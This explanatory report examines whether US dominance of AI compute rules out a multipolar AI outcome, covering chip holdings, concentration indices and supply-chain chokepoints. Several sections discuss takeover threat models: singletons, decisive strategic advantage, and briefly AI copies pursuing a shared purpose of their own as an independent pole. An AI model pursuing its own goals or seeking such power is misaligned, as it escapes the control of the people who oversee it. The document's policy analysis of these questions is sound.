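# Does concentrated computing power rule out a multipolar AI outcome?

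## What is being claimed about compute and a multipolar outcome?

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run artificial intelligence. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, takes so much compute that only a handful of developers can build it. Most of the world's compute is in the United States and belongs to a few companies.

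Some people infer from these facts that if one country or company dominates compute, the world will not have a multipolar outcome, meaning several independent centres of advanced AI. They often add that if no state dominates compute, several centres will appear without anyone arranging it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave a well-known version of the first claim in a January 2025 essay. In a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, he called well-enforced export controls on chips the most important determinant of whether the world ends up unipolar or bipolar.

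### What compute does

Commentators usually divide AI compute into two uses, training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts its data well. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks.

That division leaves out research experiments, which take a large share. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about a tenth of that paid for the final training runs behind released models. The rest went on trial runs at various scales, generating artificial training data and other research. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and the share for final runs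 was roughly 23% and 12% respectively. Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of calculations than of spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

The split matters for anyone trying to catch up, because if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a rival who learns this from the leader can skip much of the search. Denain and Wu looked for this effect in their data, but the results were inconclusive. MiniMax spent proportionally more on final runs, as a follower should, but Z.ai's split was similar to OpenAI's.

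Inference has grown to rival research as a use of compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference, which served around a billion users. Running a single copy of a large model may take only a few dozen chips, but serving millions of people or putting millions of AI workers on a problem takes far more. An actor with few chips could therefore run a stolen or downloaded frontier model, but only a small number of copies.

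### Why chips are easier to withhold than ideas

AI also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but no government has tried to ration them the way the United States rations chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave the standard explanation in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which names four properties of compute that make it governable.

Big AI data centres can be detected by their size and power use. One can cover several football fields, and the clusters that Sastry and colleagues described in 2024 already drew as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. OpenAI's whole fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, by the company's own figures. An owner could hide a site underground or inside another industrial plant, but that would add a good deal to the cost.

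The argument about power relies most on compute being excludable. Whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, most crudely by unplugging the network cable, and two users cannot have the same processing time. A published algorithm, by contrast, is very easy to copy. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

Compute is also measurable, because inspectors can count chips and each chip has a known speed and memory. Nobody has a comparable measure of how good a research team is. Finally, very few firms make the most advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the large majority of them, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds.

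Sastry and colleagues rated the other ingredients of AI, and the trained model that comes out at the end, on the same four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

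A trained model is a file, so a government can keep chips from a rival and still lose control of the model those chips produced if hackers steal it, an insider leaks it or the developer publishes it.

The paper's thesis is also narrower than the claims others have used it to support. Sastry and colleagues argued that regulators could use compute to see who is building what, steer resources and enforce rules. They wrote that compute alone does not determine what AI can do, and listed the centralisation of power among the risks of governing compute. Even if someone can withhold compute, it takes further assumptions to conclude that whoever holds it will have no rivals.

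### Poles, singletons and decisive advantage

A pole is an actor that can build and run frontier AI, or AI close to it, without another actor's permission. A multipolar outcome is a lasting situation in which several poles exist and none can dictate to the rest. In a unipolar outcome, one state, company, group or AI system has lasting power to dictate to all others.

Much of this vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) uses the word for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The idea is broader than world government. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that stayed in the background and enforced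 a few rules. Bostrom also allowed for a singleton without a ruler, which would not require anyone to monopolise chips. If a moral code tells its followers to favour one another, holdouts do better by joining once enough people follow it, and the code may spread until the whole world acts in concert.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which made these ideas famous, gives a chapter each to "Decisive Strategic Advantage" and "Multipolar Scenarios". Bostrom coined the first phrase for an actor's lead, technological and otherwise, that is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor could have such an advantage without using it, so KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group summary of the "Decisive Strategic Advantage" chapter, asks separately whether some project will gain the advantage and whether it will then form a singleton. Readers discussing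 the summary disagreed about whether America's brief monopoly on the atomic bomb had been such an advantage, but the United States did not use it to take over the world.

Some possible outcomes are neither unipolar nor multipolar. If only one country could build frontier AI, but other countries' nuclear weapons stopped it from giving them orders, the world would have only one pole, yet nobody would dictate to everyone. Other outcomes could look multipolar but have a singleton. For example, dozens of developers might have their own data centres but need a licence for each new model from a binding world authority, which would be the singleton.

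### Who counts as a pole

Bostrom's chapter is about AI projects. In KatjaGrace's summary, the question on its first page is whether a single project will get to dictate the future. The policy debate has mostly applied the same concept, decisive strategic advantage, to states. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, for example, examines the thesis that AI could give one of today's superpowers such an advantage. A conclusion about one kind of actor does not automatically apply to the other.

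*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a deliberately speculative essay from the research organisation Forethought, considers whether a country, a trading bloc or a single company could come to produce nearly all of the world's output. It considers this less likely for a company than for a country, "but strikingly plausible".

AI systems themselves might be the poles if they come to act on their own behalf. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) treats them that way and describes a sliding scale from a singleton to a "fully diluted" world where countless AIs trade in a market or compete down to subsistence. An "AI-oligopoly" of a few distinct systems in a semi-stable balance lies in between. Capability alone does not make a system a pole. KatjaGrace points out that the copies of one AI could together outperform all of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because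 different owners direct different copies. She notes that control of new technologies is usually divided this way.

Amodei's remarks show that the number of poles depends on whether one counts countries or companies. The essay on export controls counts countries, so it uses the phrase "unipolar or bipolar", meaning at most two poles. In an interview at about the same time with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, Amodei counted three to five companies in the United States able to make frontier or near-frontier models, and now one in China, for a total of four to six poles.

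### Two claims that are easy to run together

With those terms fixed, the two ideas from the start become:

- Claim A: if one country or other actor dominates compute, no multipolar outcome occurs.
- Claim B: if no state dominates compute, a multipolar outcome arises naturally.

The wording of claim B echoes Bostrom's book. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a later instalment of the same reading group, a multipolar scenario "may arise naturally, or intentionally for reasons of safety". Claim B omits the "may" and adds the condition about compute.

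Together, the two claims imply that the distribution of compute determines whether the outcome is multipolar. But it is consistent to accept one and reject the other. If ten states have equal shares of compute, and one discovers a much better training method, keeps it secret and gains a permanent lead over the other nine, then claim B is false. This doesn't contradict claim A, because nobody dominated compute. Claim B also fails if compute is spread so thinly that nobody has enough for a frontier training run, because then there are no poles at all. Claim A can fail on its own too. One country might host nearly all the chips but have laws that keep several developers independent of the government and of one another. If they remain independent and count as poles, claim A is false, but claim B is unaffected.

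As worded, the claims can contradict each other, because claim A covers any actor while claim B covers only states. If a single company owned most of the world's compute, in data centres spread over thirty countries that each had little of it, claim A would imply that there will be no multipolar outcome and claim B would imply that there will be one. Anyone who wants to keep both claims has to read claim B as "if no actor dominates".

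Who "dominates" compute also depends on whether the word means hosting, owning or using it, since a country can host hardware that one company owns and another uses. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they run on and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

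### What claim A rests on

Nobody thinks that owning chips is a form of rule in itself. The argument for claim A runs through four premises, which its short versions tend to leave unstated:

1. Compute is necessary for frontier AI.
2. Whoever holds the compute can deny it to others.
3. The resulting lead lasts.
4. The holder acts as one.

If all four premises hold, everyone else stays below the frontier and there is only one pole, which rules out a multipolar outcome. A unipolar outcome also requires the leader to turn better AI into the power to give orders. Arguments that need several premises to hold are weaker than they feel. A reader who gave each premise an 80% chance and treated them as independent would have to give all four together about a 41% chance. The premises are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because a government convinced that a lead would last forever has more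 reason to pull its companies together. If a premise fails, this argument for claim A fails, but the claim could still be true for some other reason.

One way to judge whether compute is necessary is to look at how capability varies with it. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's error falls steadily as its training compute rises. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, much faster than chips became cheaper, because developers kept buying more of them. They add that the first groups to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had large amounts of compute or grants from others who did. A developer that reached the frontier with a small fraction of its rivals' compute would be evidence against the need for large amounts of it. Steady progress in algorithms is also some evidence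 against it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls roughly threefold a year. At that rate, a developer could match last year's frontier with about a third of the compute. Better algorithms help less in catching up with this year's frontier, because the leader has them too.

Someone with physical control of a chip can easily deny others its use, but it is much harder for a government to deny computing power to its rivals. The government has to command the companies that have the chips and stop both physical exports and rental over a network, and its rivals must fail to make substitutes. The relevant evidence is therefore about smuggling, cloud contracts, the output of chipmakers the government can't control, and thefts of finished models.

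Measured lags partly show how long a lead lasts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. A lead of that length matters more when capabilities rise faster. Amodei's essay relies on this point. It argues that if China did not get millions of chips, the world would be unipolar "at least temporarily", a claim that *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* says is wrong. Amodei then raised the possibility that AI would help make smarter AI, so that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

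The AI researcher Paul Christiano took the other side in a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's summary. He argued that new technologies normally spread because selling them is more profitable than hoarding them, and that a small group with a head start still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. He said a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Deciding between the two views would require evidence on whether AI research speeds up when AI does it, and on how fast followers copy the leader.

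It is easy to overlook the assumption that the United States would act as a single unit. Forethought gives this assumption more attention than most. It argues that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, and that the United States is not currently coordinated in that way. Its AI companies compete for foreign customers. They would want to sell AI services to German factories, for example, and the resulting machines would be in Germany. Forethought describes two ways the coordination might arise. A bloc of allies could tighten existing export controls for reasons of security or ideology, or a small group could seize power at home and run the economy through obedient AI. Relevant evidence would include what powers governments have over AI developers and whether they use them. The clearest sign of coordination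 would be the pooling of developers' chips. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* compares a single Western effort to build human-level AI with several competing ones, and lists greater concentration of power among the consequences of merging them.

### One country, five developers

The United States comes close to being a country that hosts most of the world's compute and has five rival developers. The five that Epoch AI tracks are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. At the end of 2025, each used between about 0.6 million and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the processing power of its mixed stock of chips. OpenAI used the most, with less than a third of the five developers' combined total.

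If we count countries and grant the four premises, this world has a single pole, and it is unipolar if that country can also dictate to all the others. It is multipolar if we count companies, because there are five poles and none can dictate to the rest. If we count AI systems, the answer depends on whom they obey. While millions of copies take instructions from millions of customers, the systems are not poles. But if all the copies of one model began to pursue a shared purpose of their own, they would form a pole that the counts of countries and companies leave out.

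The government can change the number of poles without moving any chips. If it ordered the five companies to pool their data centres, the count by company would drop to one. If it merely required a licence for each frontier training run, the companies could keep competing as before, but they would need permission and so would no longer be poles. A customer abroad might not notice the difference for years, because five sellers would still mean lower prices and a choice of models. But if Washington forbade the sale, all five would have to refuse at once.

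## How concentrated is AI compute, and who holds it?

How much such an order would cut off depends on how much of the world's compute the US government can reach. Analysts can assign compute to a country by where the chips are, who owns them or who uses them, and these methods can give different results even for a single building. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, describes a data centre in Norway where Nscale, a British company, provides the chips to a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Those chips count as Norwegian by location, British by owner and Chinese by user.

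Chips can be counted by the country that hosts them, the owner's home country or the user's home country, and each count matters to a different government. The host country can send in inspectors or cut the power. The owner's home country can give orders to the company. The user's home country can usually do neither, although its company benefits from the chips. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, show that hosting and ownership can differ widely. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the positions they record in the AI supply chain, while operations on Swiss soil account for one. Vietnamese firms hold one position, but Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov add that neither hosting operations nor being home to a company is enough to establish that a government has control.

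### Where the chips are

Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. These figures, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, come from its AI Chip Imports explorer, launched in October 2026. Epoch AI derives them mainly from customs records. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the explorer, explains that customs records can be used this way because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Most chips therefore cross a border and leave a record before anyone installs them.

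The American share of AI compute is rising, and the United States reportedly took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Reasons include export controls and China's reliance on weaker chip models.

The accuracy of customs records depends on what traders declare, and two countries' records of the same trade can disagree. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

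Another approach is to list the large clusters of chips one by one, but China publishes little about its own. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch AI's data on clusters, warned that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and are lower bounds, so a ratio calculated from such a list tends to exaggerate the American lead. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

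### Who owns them

Five American hyperscalers, the companies that build and own the largest cloud data centres, hold most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or some five million H100-equivalents, and Meta had about a tenth. Epoch AI puts the share of Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

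To produce these numbers, Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer has sold, using earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage, and then assigns the chips to buyers using similar evidence. Much of this is uncertain, so Epoch AI runs a simulation that repeatedly draws plausible values for the total number of chips and each buyer's share, and reports the median result. To add up different chips, it converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each model's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, by that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

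Epoch AI counts a technology company as the owner of some data centres that belong partly to outside investors. "Chinese" means that the buyer is based in mainland China; it doesn't indicate whether the state owns the chips. Nationality also depends on the company's home country, not the data centre's location, so an American hyperscaler's data centre in Ireland counts as American here but as foreign in the customs data.

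China's share of AI compute is about twice as large by location as by ownership, and smuggling would explain most of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. That puts the total at around 2 million, a tenth of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide by then. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) also finds large-scale smuggling, with more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China, according to its data.

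### Who uses them

OpenAI rents compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, so neither company owns much compute itself.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. It converted OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of data centre power into H100-equivalents, using the specifications of Nvidia's chips, and got about 1.7 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16 billion of spending on cloud compute that year gives a broadly similar figure. The number of chips running worldwide is harder to estimate because buyers need time to install them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation and OpenAI used 11% of them. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were, and OpenAI used 14%. The estimate excludes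 the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which might add a quarter to OpenAI's total.

Anthropic probably had a little over a million H100-equivalents, and xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX, had 600,000 to 700,000. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are much rougher because their parent companies use the same kinds of chips for other things. Google says that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. Meta needs a great deal of compute to choose the posts and ads people see on Instagram, which it now does with large models built much like language models. Epoch AI's first guess is that each lab gets about half of its parent's compute, or about 15% of the world total for the two labs combined.

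The five frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A government that could commandeer all the rest for a frontier project would probably have more than the five combined, without anyone making another chip. The remaining share may shrink, however. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. It offers this as an illustration, since neither growth rate is sure to hold.

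The users of AI chips can change much faster than their owners. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre from its competitor xAI. The data centre has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, close to half of what xAI had been using a few months earlier. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, reports that some Asian data centres went looking for American customers in November, after new American chip rules came in. If they find them, the American share of compute, measured by user, will rise even though no chips move.

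A Chinese developer can benefit from computing power even when the data centre's location, owner and user are all American. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that America's lead in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a platform on which to spread. When an American cloud company runs an open-weight Chinese model for an American customer, the developer gains influence and its model reaches people it could not serve from its own data centres.

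Renting also affects which companies count as poles, because a company that rents chips can use them only as long as its suppliers allow it. If Amazon were the only company with chips to rent, it could shut Anthropic down. In practice, Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and xAI, and OpenAI has at least five suppliers, so neither would go out of business if one supplier refused to serve it. Losing a supplier would still hurt, because nobody has hundreds of thousands of spare chips. All the main suppliers are also American, so an order from the US government could reach every one of them.

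### Why published ratios differ

The US share of compute, 72%, is about seven times China's 10%. Dan Wang uses the same ratio in *America and China*, an essay in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency. Other published ratios are five in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, nine in Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), and roughly ten in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). In December 2026, Pilz and Khan of the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, gave ratios of 11 to 1 by the compute's location and 8.1 to 1 by its user.

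The two ratios from Pilz and Khan differ because Chinese companies rent chips abroad, which count toward China's total by user but not by location. If the American total were the same in both counts, Chinese users would have about a third more compute than is located in China. But American companies also use chips abroad, which raises the ratio by user, so Chinese companies probably rent more than that abroad.

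Smuggling could account for a good part of the remaining spread. Epoch AI's median estimates imply that China had about 1.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Adding smuggled chips brings the total to 1.6 million with the low estimate for smuggling and 2.9 million with the high one. If the United States had 72% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold, its lead was about nine to one in the first case and five to one in the second.

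AI Futures Project cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. It also tentatively estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If they would pay American prices without the controls, American companies' spending bought more than six times as much compute.

The date of an estimate also matters, because most of the world's AI compute is very new. The total stock tripled in 2025, so a country that added nothing that year would have lost two-thirds of its share. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the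 third quarter of 2026. That is about as much computing power as all of China had at the end of 2025.

National totals also don't show how many companies share the compute, so Pilz and Khan compare developers too. They project that the top five in the United States will have on average 10 times as much compute as the top five in China, with an 80% chance that the ratio is between 6 and 18. The gap is wider for small Chinese developers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai did together, and OpenAI spent even more. These ratios could change without any new chips if developers in one country pooled their compute, and Parrack considers the objection that China might do this while the United States could not. At ten to one, though, China's top five developers together would have only about half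 as much compute as the average developer in the American top five.

Measuring data centres by their electric power gives the smallest gap. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of capacity in the United States by the end of 2026 and over 24 in China, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. They note that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. Their figures cover data centres in general, including the many that store files and run websites, and a gigawatt of older or weaker chips provides less computing power than a gigawatt of new ones. The comparison still helps show that China is held back by a shortage of good chips rather than of buildings and power connections.

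### Why memory bandwidth narrows the gap

All the ratios in H100-equivalents measure how fast chips do arithmetic, which is a reasonable measure for training but works less well for inference. A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each piece. The chip can spend more time waiting for data than calculating, in which case its speed depends mainly on its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read from memory.

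Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, around American limits on processing power. By Nvidia's specifications, it has about 15% of the H100's speed at 8-bit arithmetic but almost 20% more memory bandwidth. IFP's *The H20 Problem*, which argues for tighter controls, warned of a pending export of over 1.3 million H20s to companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. That order is equivalent to about 195,000 H100s by processing power and about 1.55 million by memory bandwidth, a roughly eightfold difference. Counting by bandwidth therefore puts China closer to the United States than counting by processing power does, as long as chips like the H20 make up a much larger share of China's stock than of America's.

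This advantage may be fading. Epoch AI has built an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Using this index, Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, largely because of newer chips, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Most of the newest chips go to American companies, so a measure of inference could now favour the United States, although it favoured China when the H20 was current.

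### How many equal holders would that be?

Economists often sum up how concentrated a market is by squaring each participant's share and adding the squares. The result is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopolist gives an index of 1. Four holders with a quarter each give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized holders that would produce that index, which is four in the second example.

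By country, the index is between 0.53 and 0.56, equivalent to slightly fewer than two equal holders. The American and Chinese shares alone give 0.72² + 0.10² = 0.53, and the other 18% would add at most 0.03, if one country held all of it. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market counts as highly concentrated above 0.18.

The five hyperscalers own 71% of AI compute. If they held equal shares of 14.2%, the index, which is the sum of squared shares, would be 0.10 before counting other owners. Unequal shares or additional owners can only raise it, so the world has the equivalent of at most ten equal owners. The hyperscalers' shares are in fact unequal. With Google at a quarter of the total, Meta at a tenth, and the rest of the 71% split evenly among Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, the index is at least 0.12, equivalent to fewer than nine equal owners.

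When compute is counted by who uses it, rough estimates for the five frontier developers give a concentration index of only about 0.03, equivalent to as many as 35 users of equal size. Thirty-five is an upper limit because nobody has a good breakdown of who uses the other half or more of the world's compute, and a few large users there would lower the number.

| Counting compute by | Index | Equivalent number of equal holders |
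|---|---|---|
| Country where the chips are | 0.53 to 0.56 | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| Company that owns them | at least 0.12 | at most 8.6 |
| Organisation that uses them | at least 0.03 | at most about 35 |

The same chips look like a near-duopoly or a fairly open market, depending on how they are grouped. The index by country is also misleading because it hides the size of the largest holder's lead. One country has about seven times as much compute as the next, and several others have small shares. Yet the index is almost the same as the 0.50 that would result if two countries each had half the world's compute. Describing today's distribution as "slightly fewer than two equal holders" therefore wrongly suggests a balance of power.

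The index by company has a different weakness because it doesn't account for who can give orders to whom. It treats Amazon, Google and Microsoft as independent, which they are when they compete for customers. But if the US government gave all of them the same order, they would act as one holder with at least 71% of the world's compute, and counting them that way would raise the index to 0.50 or more.

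Shares also don't show absolute size, which may matter more for whether a country can build frontier AI. A tenth of the world's compute at the end of 2025 was about 2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI was using then and about twenty times what it had at the end of 2023. China's difficulty is that no single developer has all of that compute. The largest tenant of Chinese data centres leases about a fifth of the country's capacity, according to Everlyn and colleagues. If AI chips were spread in the same proportion, that tenant would have had about 400,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what OpenAI had at the end of 2024.

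## Which parts of the chip supply chain let one country limit another's compute?

The world's stock of AI compute is growing so fast that a government can limit another country's share mainly by blocking its access to new chips. It can do this at a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that they or their governments can deny others access to it.

### From design to data centre

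Nvidia, an American company with no chip factories of its own, designs most AI chips. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration along the supply chain, puts Nvidia's market share at about 86%. Chip designers depend on specialised software, and three firms sell about 74% of it. Two of them, Synopsys and Cadence, are American. The third, Siemens EDA, is German-owned but operates mainly from the United States.

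Design is a weak chokepoint against China, because the Chinese electronics company Huawei already designs its own AI chips, the Ascend series. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI expects Ascend chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, largely because of manufacturing limits. Ascend chips are also harder to program, and Huawei's software for running models on them, first released in 2018, is still far less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

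Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes EUV machines. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy them, so it uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI thinks Chinese substitutes for advanced lithography machines are unlikely before 2030.

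According to Akimitsu, TSMC's lead in fabrication gives Taiwan 92% of the most advanced processor manufacturing. Insurance Journal (2026) puts Taiwan's share at 62%, perhaps because it counts more kinds of chips as advanced. The closest the United States has to a substitute is TSMC's own site in Arizona. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* describes the start of production at one plant there as a good sign, but says the site is still far from being able to replace Taiwan.

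China can partly compensate for coarser circuits by making bigger chips, but a bigger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of working chips of area A is roughly:

Y = e^(−D × A)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect density, only about 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI chips would work. Huawei's latest AI chip has two processor dies (pieces of silicon) of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the previous model. At that defect density, the smaller size would raise the share of working dies from 18% to 35%.

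High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips wired together vertically, sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make essentially all of it. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is only starting to produce HBM in volume, and Chinese HBM is about two generations behind.

TSMC also does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory. China is in a better position here. Foreign chipmakers have sent packaging work to Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades, and China can still import most of the machines for bonding chips on top of one another.

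Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble many of the finished servers, but other firms could take over this work much faster than anyone could replace TSMC. China has some leverage through parts. *Chained to China* (2025), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, warns about printed circuit boards. Most of these reach America inside products from other countries, so China would find it hard to withhold them from only American buyers. A cut-off would also hurt China, because its hardware export boom depends on American data centre construction, according to a Bloomberg Economics analysis reported in *Why US midterm sweep could cost China's AI exports* (Hsiao, 2026).

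A data centre building can go up in about two years, but getting electricity to it can take longer. Akimitsu reports that a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid, up from less than two in 2008, and that new transmission lines can take four to eight years. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and projections for 2028 range from 6.7% to 12%. Electricity limits how many chips the country can run, but it is not a chokepoint, because no foreign supplier can cut it off.

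### How American law reaches foreign factories

Of these steps, the United States is strongest in design, design software and some of the machines inside chip factories. Through the foreign direct product rule, it uses the software and machines to restrict where factories abroad can send their goods. Export law ordinarily covers goods that leave a country's territory, but this rule also covers goods that have never been in America. It applies to goods going to particular countries, companies or uses if their maker used certain American technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment comes from such technology.

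Suppose a Chinese company asks TSMC to make an AI chip it has designed. TSMC's factories use machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. US export rules therefore cover the chip, and TSMC needs a licence from the US Department of Commerce to ship it from Taiwan to China. If TSMC shipped it without a licence, the US government could fine TSMC or cut it off from American machines, software and spare parts. Korean memory plants use the same suppliers, so the rules cover their HBM too.

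Without such a rule, American controls would often shift sales to foreign competitors. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), an economic model of export controls by the American think tank ITIF, assumes that if Washington does not use the rule, firms in places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the EU could pick up the business American chipmakers lose.

The rule works only if the manufacturer knows who its customer is. In 2024, Huawei got about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a rule issued in November 2026 that tightened Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories.

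AI Futures Project argues that TSMC is in the American sphere of influence because it depends on equipment from America and its allies. But America can't withhold its allies' equipment by itself. Cutting a country off from a type of equipment requires every government with a supplier to refuse. The Netherlands can keep EUV machines from China on its own because it has the only supplier. Epoch AI lists a gap in the export controls on machines that etch vertical connections through silicon. The controls cover Lam Research's machines but not those of its Japanese competitor, Tokyo Electron. When the United States extended its export controls to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls.

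The United States shares the power to block chip supplies with several other countries. Together with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, it can keep the best chips from China. But Taiwan, the Netherlands or South Korea could also stop most new compute from reaching the United States, by withholding fabrication, lithography machines or memory, respectively. American law can forbid a factory in Taiwan to serve China without being able to make it produce chips for America.

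### How concentration changes along the chain

Akimitsu measures the steps with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, on which a monopoly scores 1, using figures as of July 2026.

| Step | Counted by | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | Firm | 19% | 0.11 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Firm | 63% (top three) | 0.14 |
| Chip design software | Firm | 74% (top three) | 0.20 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Firm | 57% | 0.42 |
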